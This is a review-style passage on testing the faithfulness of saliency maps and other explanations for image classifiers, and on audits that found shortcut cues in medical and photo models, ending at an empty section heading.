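In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after replacing its weights with random numbers. The original weights contain everything the network learned in training, so a map that looks the same without them cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of one of the networks, the photograph classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps from the last layers to the first, and compared the map with the original after each step. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM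 map by a Guided Backpropagation map. They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it supported the label.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Edges often coincide with the object in the picture, so the maps look like sensible explanations.

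Some verdicts depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling, and the map's absolute values still resembled the originals, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A user who saw only absolute values would have missed the change. Grad-CAM passed overall, but on one measure, structural similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

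A map can also stay the same because the image contains nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a single digit on an empty background. The trained and the random network may both yield a map of the digit, and for the trained network that map may be correct. They therefore built tasks where the correct map should differ between the two networks. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test after failing the original one. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the new test is too weak to tell methods apart, and they do not conclude that Guided Backpropagation is reliable.

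Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods can also pass for a bad reason. Structural similarity compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is tiny, which the test counts as a large change. Pure noise therefore gets one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain why gradient maps do so well.

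Binder and colleagues also object to scrambling the layers from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot influence the label whatever happens in the layers above, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. They measured faithfulness by replacing parts of the image with a blurred copy. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had looked better under scrambling.

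A revised test no longer asks whether two maps are similar. It compares how complex they are, as *REPEAT* (2024) explains. A map from a random network should be scattered, and one from a trained network more focused. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to classifiers of remote-sensing images, gives the score as

$$\Psi=\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

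where $\xi$ is the complexity of the map, for example its entropy, which is high when importance is spread over the whole image. If the entropy is 6 for the random network and 4 for the trained one, the score is 0.5. A method that produces only noise scores about zero, and so does an edge detector, so the revision fixes the problem with noise. It still cannot tell whether a focused map is focused on the right place. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists further variants, such as scrambling from the bottom layers upwards or averaging the results over noisy copies of the image.

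Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original scrambling test to HiT, a transformer designed to give patch-level explanations, and finds that HiT's maps change a great deal as its layers become random. The maps are therefore unlikely to be mere edge detection, but given Binder and colleagues' objections, this result is not evidence that they mark the right patches.

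### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion tests remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure the classifier's accuracy. If the map is right, accuracy should fall more than when other pixels are removed. But photographs with missing pixels look unlike the training data, and a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the drop was due to the unfamiliar look of the images.

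Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), accounts for this. The researchers compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets and delete the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels. At each level they train five networks from scratch and record their accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper fall in accuracy indicates a better map. On three collections of photographs, deleting the pixels ranked highest by gradient maps, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Deleting those ranked highest by VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, lowered it far more than random deletion.

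However, the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if a model relies on one feature and a retrained model does equally well with another, ROAR will reject a correct explanation. This could happen with a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's marker and the heat map correctly highlights it. If researchers delete the marker and retrain, and the new network stays as accurate by learning to use the lungs, the map that exposed the fault gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant information and delete increasing amounts, hoping to see when the last copy disappears. Deletion without retraining has a similar weakness. If either of two marks is enough for the label, removing one changes nothing, and the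 mark is wrongly scored as irrelevant.

ROAR is also sensitive to the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph without using any heat map. Retrained networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle of the same total area. Under ROAR, the rectangle would look like a much better explanation, although neither choice depends on the network. They then blurred real heat maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. The results of Hooker and colleagues may partly reflect this bias, since they noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while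 the others removed scattered pixels.

Researchers continue to use these scores. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that the same explanation method yields different maps depending on how the network was trained. Training networks to withstand small malicious changes to the image made their gradient maps sparser, but accuracy on one standard collection of small photographs fell from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. They then smoothed the feature maps inside the network to make the heat maps more stable, and 65 participants found the results more trustworthy. They used ROAD to check that the maps were still faithful. Song and colleagues found that ROAD gives better scores to blurry maps, so a good score after smoothing is weak evidence of faithfulness.

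### Planting a cue

Researchers can be more certain which features a network uses if they control what the label depends on. If they only add a watermark to all X-rays of cancer patients, a network could ignore it and still use the tumours. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test, where the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. Networks could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

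Their solution is to keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then alter only the images whose new label is positive, for instance by adding a watermark. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. With $r=0.5$, the original content of the image is useless for predicting the new label, so any network that gets over 95 per cent right on a reasonably large test set must be using the alteration.

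Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused bird species, with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks passed 95 per cent. For these, the researchers calculated the share of a map's total importance that fell inside the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

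Here $s_i$ is the importance that the map gives to pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1, because nothing outside the region carries information about the label. None of the five methods, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have scored 40 per cent, so SHAP was informative, but it still put almost a third of the importance in the wrong place. On an X-ray, that third could fall on the lungs and make a watermark detector appear to rely partly on anatomy.

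This experiment tests whether a map finds a cue that the network uses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) tested whether a map also highlights a cue that the network does not use. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help to predict the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version.

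Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on images like those in their training set and 0.79 on images where the watermark predicted nothing. Clark and colleagues produced heat maps for test images with and without the watermark, using five methods that included Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. The watermark lit up in the maps of all three groups of networks, even those that had never seen one in training, and a plain edge detector produced similar pictures. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3 per cent.

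These results cast doubt on a well-known 2019 study in which researchers used LRP to explain a classifier of horses and cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which the researchers took as evidence that the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings and found that it highlighted a watermark whether or not the watermark was useful to the network. The 2019 classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the LRP map alone could not establish this.

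People could disagree about what the correct map should be. If half of a network's training images have watermarks, the network may have to take the watermarks into account to subtract them from, say, a dog's ear underneath. A map that highlights such a watermark describes the computation correctly, even though the watermark is not evidence for "dog". This defence does not apply to the networks that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks. A stronger reservation is that Clark and colleagues used absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs in an Integrated Gradients map change with the network even when the absolute values hardly do. Clark and colleagues also did not include Grad-CAM among their five methods.

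A shortcut that the map doesn't highlight is a bigger problem for an inspector than a harmless marker that it does. Clark and colleagues found that the same watermark received much less importance when they reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low values, even though the image contained the same information. Inspectors can therefore miss a cue just because of how the software stores the image. Shortcuts without sharp edges, such as the overall exposure of a film, may be even easier to miss.

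### Comparing maps with doctors' outlines

Planted cues are artificial, and hospitals want to know how explanations perform on real disease. To test this, researchers usually have experts outline the abnormality and measure how well the heat map matches. A team that included Adriel Saporta and Pranav Rajpurkar, the lead author of CheXNet, did this for chest X-rays in 2022. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, they tested seven heat map methods on ten conditions, and all seven located the abnormalities less well than radiologists did. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The team suspected that low resolution was part of the problem. The maps had 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretched them over X-rays of typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square about 143 pixels wide.

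da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, made a similar comparison for microscope images of lymph nodes, with outlines of tumour tissue on 2,847 small image patches. The main measure was intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers. If both cover 100 pixels and share 60, the result is 60/140, or 0.43. For the most accurate of three networks, the score ranged from 0.38 for Grad-CAM to 0.52 for its successor Grad-CAM++. A perfect score of 1 is not a realistic target, because experts also draw the borders of a tumour differently.

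All these scores measure how well a map agrees with doctors about where the disease is, not how faithfully it shows what the classifier used. If a classifier detects collapsed lungs from the chest drain, a faithful map marks the drain and scores badly, while a method that highlights the lung whatever the classifier does would score well. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the map or the classifier is wrong. A high score is also ambiguous, since a tumour may stand out in the image the way Clark and colleagues' watermark did.

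da Silva offers an argument against this suspicion. Across 15 combinations of network and explanation method, the more accurate networks had maps that agreed better with the outlines, with a rank correlation of 0.81. If the networks relied on spurious cues, da Silva reasons, higher accuracy would not bring the maps closer to the tumours. But the 15 combinations come from only three networks, all trained on the same collection of images, where a shared shortcut would go unnoticed. Like the clinicians' review of PulmoX-Net's maps, the comparison also left out every image that a network had misclassified.

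### When methods and tests disagree

da Silva also ran a deletion test on the same explanations, replacing the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averaging the fall in the network's probability. The order of the methods was not the same:

| Method | Overlap with experts' outlines | Average fall in probability under deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME (average of three ways to divide the image) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
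| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME (square grids) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The overlap figures are for the most accurate network, and the deletion figures are averages over all three networks. SHAP ranks third on overlap and first on deletion, and Grad-CAM ranks last on both. SHAP scored lower than Grad-CAM++ on overlap, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deletion test did not involve retraining, so Hooker and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar images applies to it.

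The maps also differ between methods. da Silva measured how much the regions highlighted by two methods overlap, on a scale where 0.6 means that two regions of equal size share 60 per cent of their area. The values range from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and the square-grid version of LIME, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and the averaged version. A pathologist who switched tools could therefore see about half of the highlighted area move, even though the network and its label were the same.

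da Silva nevertheless takes the higher values as a good sign. If methods based on different principles point to the same region, it is more likely to have influenced the label, and software could show pathologists the regions that at least two methods have in common. This would work if the methods made independent errors. The experiment by Clark and colleagues is a counterexample, since all five of their methods highlighted a watermark that some of the networks had never learned to use. Agreement between methods may mean only that they respond to the same conspicuous edges.

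*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) tested both the maps and the evaluations of them, and concluded that current evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each rests on its own assumptions. A maker can therefore choose a test that its explanation tool passes. An auditor should ask which test the maker used and whether it involved a fault like the one she is looking for. If she is worried about hospital markers, the most relevant evidence would be a test in which the maker trained copies of the classifier with and without a planted marker, and the tool produced different maps for them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test every new attribution method against known answers before anyone deploys it. Outsiders can seldom run such tests, because training the copies requires the training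 data.

### Tests of prototype explanations

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet also need testing, even though their class scores come from the comparisons they display. As Le, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), each feature value in a deep network draws on a large part of the image, so a match displayed as a patch of lung may depend on something outside that patch. Researchers can check this by removing the matched region and seeing whether the similarity score and the label change.

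Studies of prototypes in medical imaging rarely test whether their explanations are faithful. Le and colleagues reviewed 486 such studies and analysed 101 of them in depth. Of these 101, 26 offered explicit explanations in the form of image parts or similar cases, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful. The selection favoured papers with new designs, so the proportion may differ for routine applications, but one would expect such a test in papers that introduce new designs.

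Prototypes can also represent shortcuts, such as text markers on X-rays or coloured objects in photographs of skin. Because each prototype has its own weight in the class score, developers can remove such a prototype from the score by setting its weight to zero, as they have done with a network called PIP-Net. They can then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses without the shortcut, even if they are unsure exactly which pixels the prototype responds to.

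## Audits in which explanations exposed faults in a classifier

Developers can remove a shortcut or measure its effect only after somebody has found it. Explanations have helped auditors find shortcuts in several well-documented cases. In the most convincing ones, the auditors formed a hypothesis from the explanation, then confirmed it by changing the images or testing the classifier on data from other sources.

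### A horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers of everyday photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patterns of edges across the image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at finding horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The network's average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right photographs first, was 82 per cent, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80 per cent. In hindsight the 80 per cent looks suspicious, because the same classifier scored only 48 per cent for cows and 50 per cent for sheep.

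Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where one photograph had a copyright tag. The researchers then looked through the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

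Clark and colleagues later found that LRP can highlight a watermark that a network never learned to use, so the maps alone proved little. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the tag influenced the label, regardless of how reliable the heat maps are. The tag cannot explain the classifier's whole score, because four fifths of the horse photographs did not have one. Many of those came from riding competitions, and the maps for these photographs highlighted hurdles.

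The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them. Researchers now use the name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts.

### Clustering heat maps

Checking heat maps one by one is slow, and a person may miss a recurring odd patch. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps for a class into groups. It computes a map for every image in the class, links similar maps, and estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the links.

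Suppose there are four maps, and the first two resemble each other, as do the last two. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links. Then

$$D-W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of separate groups, here two. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so analysts look for a few values near zero followed by a clear gap.

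SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another. In the other two groups, they highlighted the tag, in upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes these edges are mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They confirmed it by padding the images in other ways, which strongly affected the network's output.

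A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it represents a fault. Because SpRAy sorts heat maps, it is also unlikely to find a shortcut that leaves no recurring pattern in them, such as the overall exposure of an X-ray.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, first became suspicious of their pneumonia classifier because of its accuracy figures. They had trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. On X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training, it was 0.815.

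The likely reason was that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. A classifier that can tell where an X-ray comes from can therefore do well on the combined set without recognising the disease. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule based only on the hospital would reach an AUROC of 0.861.

They then trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, which it did correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sources. Heat maps for this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The two sources used different tokens. The maps show how the second network recognised the hospital, so they are only indirect evidence about the pneumonia classifier.

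The confirmation came from an experiment without heat maps. Zech and colleagues put together five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from either source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. Only the distribution of the cases between the sources differed. If the classifiers exploited the hospital, a more uneven distribution should make them look better at home without helping them in Indiana:

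| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifier trained on the balanced set did about equally well at every site. The other four did better on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same for all four.

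Explanations contributed less to this audit than its reputation suggests. The heat maps identified one cue, the token, but covering it would not have solved the problem. On average, the second network could identify the source of an NIH X-ray with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of 36 of the image's 49 regions. Zech and colleagues suspect that it detected subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

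Rudin thinks an explainable model would have revealed the word "portable", but Zech and colleagues discovered it without one. Another network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they looked through the images themselves. Among patients with portable X-rays, pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so even a classifier built for a single hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut.

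Later work tried to stop classifiers from learning such cues. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The direction matters because when patients are too ill to stand, technicians often X-ray them from the front. The classifier did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way.

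### COVID-19 models that used markers and image borders

In 2020, many research groups announced classifiers that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, became suspicious of how several of these groups had assembled their data. The positive X-rays came from an online collection of 408 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative ones came from the much larger NIH collection that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used for CheXNet. So anything that distinguished the two collections also predicted the diagnosis.

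The auditors had to build the classifiers themselves. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers were publishing instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, and that the same instructions can produce different models because training is partly random. The audit's results therefore apply to the published classifiers only as far as the auditors' replicas resemble them.

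DeGrave and colleagues trained one set of models on data like that of the earlier studies and another on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that both sets had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from their own collections. On each other's X-rays, the AUROC fell to 0.70 and 0.76. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. The drop suggested that the models relied on shortcuts but did not show what they were.

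The auditors used two kinds of explanation to look for the shortcuts. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the corners and the diaphragm. The auditors also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The auditors had trained the generators without using the classifiers, so these changes showed how the image collections differed, not necessarily what the classifiers used. The classifiers did, however, usually reverse their labels when given the altered X-rays.

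To test the markers on their own, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Because pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a classifier, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. None lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much as the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the negative one more. DeGrave later reported a significant difference between markers and random patches across 20 randomly chosen X-rays.

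The auditors tested the borders in a similar way. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive X-rays. When the auditors moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than with nearly all random patches.

According to DeGrave, training on only the central 75 per cent of each X-ray, which removes most of the text, did not improve accuracy on the other collection. Accuracy on outside X-rays did improve when the positive and negative X-rays came from closely matched sources. The AUROC was then about 0.8 both on those X-rays and on X-rays from the same source as the training data, where it had earlier been 0.99. The models therefore recognised the disease much less well than the earlier figure suggested.

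Good results on outside data do not rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the training data and the outside data, a classifier that recognises men will appear to recognise the disease in both. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead of explanations, but a classifier that uses this kind of shortcut could pass validation at several hospitals.

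### Skin classifiers offered to the public

A dermatologist judges a mole partly by its colours and texture, which may cover the same area, so she learns little from a heat map that highlights the whole mole. Su-In Lee, a computer scientist who worked on both the COVID-19 audit and a later audit of skin classifiers, makes this point in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). The later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, used counterfactual images.

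They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third, DeepDerm, was a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and the fourth imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. The fifth was a 2018 version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier whose makers later obtained European approval for a newer version. None of the five did well on the only test collection that was certain not to overlap with their training data.

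The audit worked as follows:

1. For each classifier and each of two image collections, the auditors trained a generator that turns a photograph into a pair of altered versions, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. They designed the training so that the generator would change a feature only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction.
2. They discarded pairs that did not produce the intended labels or that contained visible flaws.
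3. Two dermatologists independently compared the images in each pair, in random order and without knowing which image the classifier had labelled malignant. They said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
4. The auditors counted how often each difference occurred and which label it went with.

The generator adds flaws to every picture it makes. Comparing two generated images with each other, instead of with the original, keeps auditors from mistaking those flaws for reasons behind the classifier's decision. This partly answers Kelly and colleagues' objection that such methods use one black box to explain another.

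Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and in nearly every case it made "malignant" more likely, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on magnified images taken with a dermatoscope, which its makers had never trained it on. The dermatologists also noted differences that should not matter, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and an overall pink tint.

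The auditors tested the tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and recording each classifier's output. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. Lighting or camera settings could therefore change the result a user gets. Hair and pigment patterns are much harder to change on their own, so the auditors independently confirmed only the effect of colour. The evidence for the other features still depends on the generators.

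The images labelled malignant also often had darker surrounding skin, especially for the model imitating the competition winner, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting, because the generators may change both together. Both possibilities worry them, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin.

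The audit also depended on what developers were willing to share. Those behind other prominent skin classifiers declined to provide their models, and the auditors could not obtain the newer, approved version of ModelDerm. The law determines whether outsiders can demand such access. The auditors released their generators and the retrained competition model as *Dermatology AI audit* (2023), and published the final paper as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

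### Removing the part that should matter

An auditor can also remove the part of an image that a classifier should need. If the classifier still works on chest X-rays without the lungs, something else in the images must predict the label. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several versions of 93,203 X-rays from Spain: the full images, the lungs alone, and everything except the lungs. Because a precise cut-out leaves the outline of the lungs visible, they also made versions with a rectangular cut-out.

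Networks trained and tested on images without lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. The patient's age and sex and the direction of the beam together gave only 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks must have used other cues in the images. To check whether signs of disease remained visible outside the lungs, Sourget and colleagues showed a sample of the images to a radiology resident. In images without lungs, he found only two of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. On full X-rays from the NIH, the networks trained without lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of the cues seem to have been specific to the Spanish collection.

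Networks trained on full images also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This comparison is less reliable because both kinds of image look unlike the training data, the same problem Hooker and colleagues found with deletion tests.

The researchers used SHAP to look for the cues. Its maps highlighted pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts, a shortcut a doctor can easily understand. They also highlighted parts of the image border where nobody could see anything relevant.

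The eye photographs in the same study show how a heat map can wrongly reassure auditors. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the pale cup inside it. Networks given everything except the disc did little better than chance, and SHAP highlighted the disc, so a shortcut seemed unlikely. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images given to a network trained on discs alone, its AUROC rose to 1.0. The network was evidently using the size of the disc, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The test does not prove that networks trained on full photographs also use disc size, but a heat map that highlights the disc cannot rule it out.

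### Searching the network's internal features

Newer audits examine the network's internal features instead of its response to one image at a time. Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues presented one tool for this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). SemanticLens collects the image patches that each neuron responds to most strongly and passes them through a second model trained on pictures and captions. An auditor can then type a phrase and find the neurons whose patches match it. Dreyer and colleagues used the tool to check whether a melanoma classifier's features match the criteria dermatologists use, and to find neurons linked to spurious cues along with the training images behind them.

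A search of this kind covers the whole model, so an auditor doesn't need to come across the right image by chance. But the second model may describe a medical feature badly, and finding a neuron that responds to rulers does not prove that rulers affect the label. To test this, the auditor has to switch the neuron off or remove the ruler and rerun the classifier. The search also requires the network's internal values, which makers of commercial products seldom give to outsiders.

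### Audits that needed no explanation

*Gender Shades* (2018), one of the most influential audits of image classifiers, used no explanations. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. They gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared error rates by sex and skin type. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

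Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini recorded the companies' response in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicly naming the companies helped reduce errors, though with so few companies other causes are possible.

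An error rate is easier to defend than a heat map when a company disputes the result, and outsiders can measure it by submitting images. But it doesn't show why the classifier fails, and auditors have to decide in advance which groups to compare. *Gender Shades* could not have found that a classifier relied on a hospital's marker unless somebody had thought to sort the images by marker.

Auditors who already suspect that a classifier relies on a particular cue can often test for it without an explanation tool. DeGrave's thesis describes researchers who compared a European-approved skin cancer classifier's outputs before and after they drew on patients' skin with surgical ink, and found that the ink changed the outputs. Others sorted X-rays by whether they showed a chest drain, and found that classifiers for collapsed lung depended on the drains. *Training certified detectives to track down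 the intrinsic shortcuts* tests data for shortcuts before anyone builds a classifier. Its "detectives" are models that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

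Explanations are therefore most useful when nobody yet suspects the cue a classifier relies on. Heat maps revealed the reliance on copyright tags and filled-in borders before anyone was looking for it.

### Faults that nobody reports

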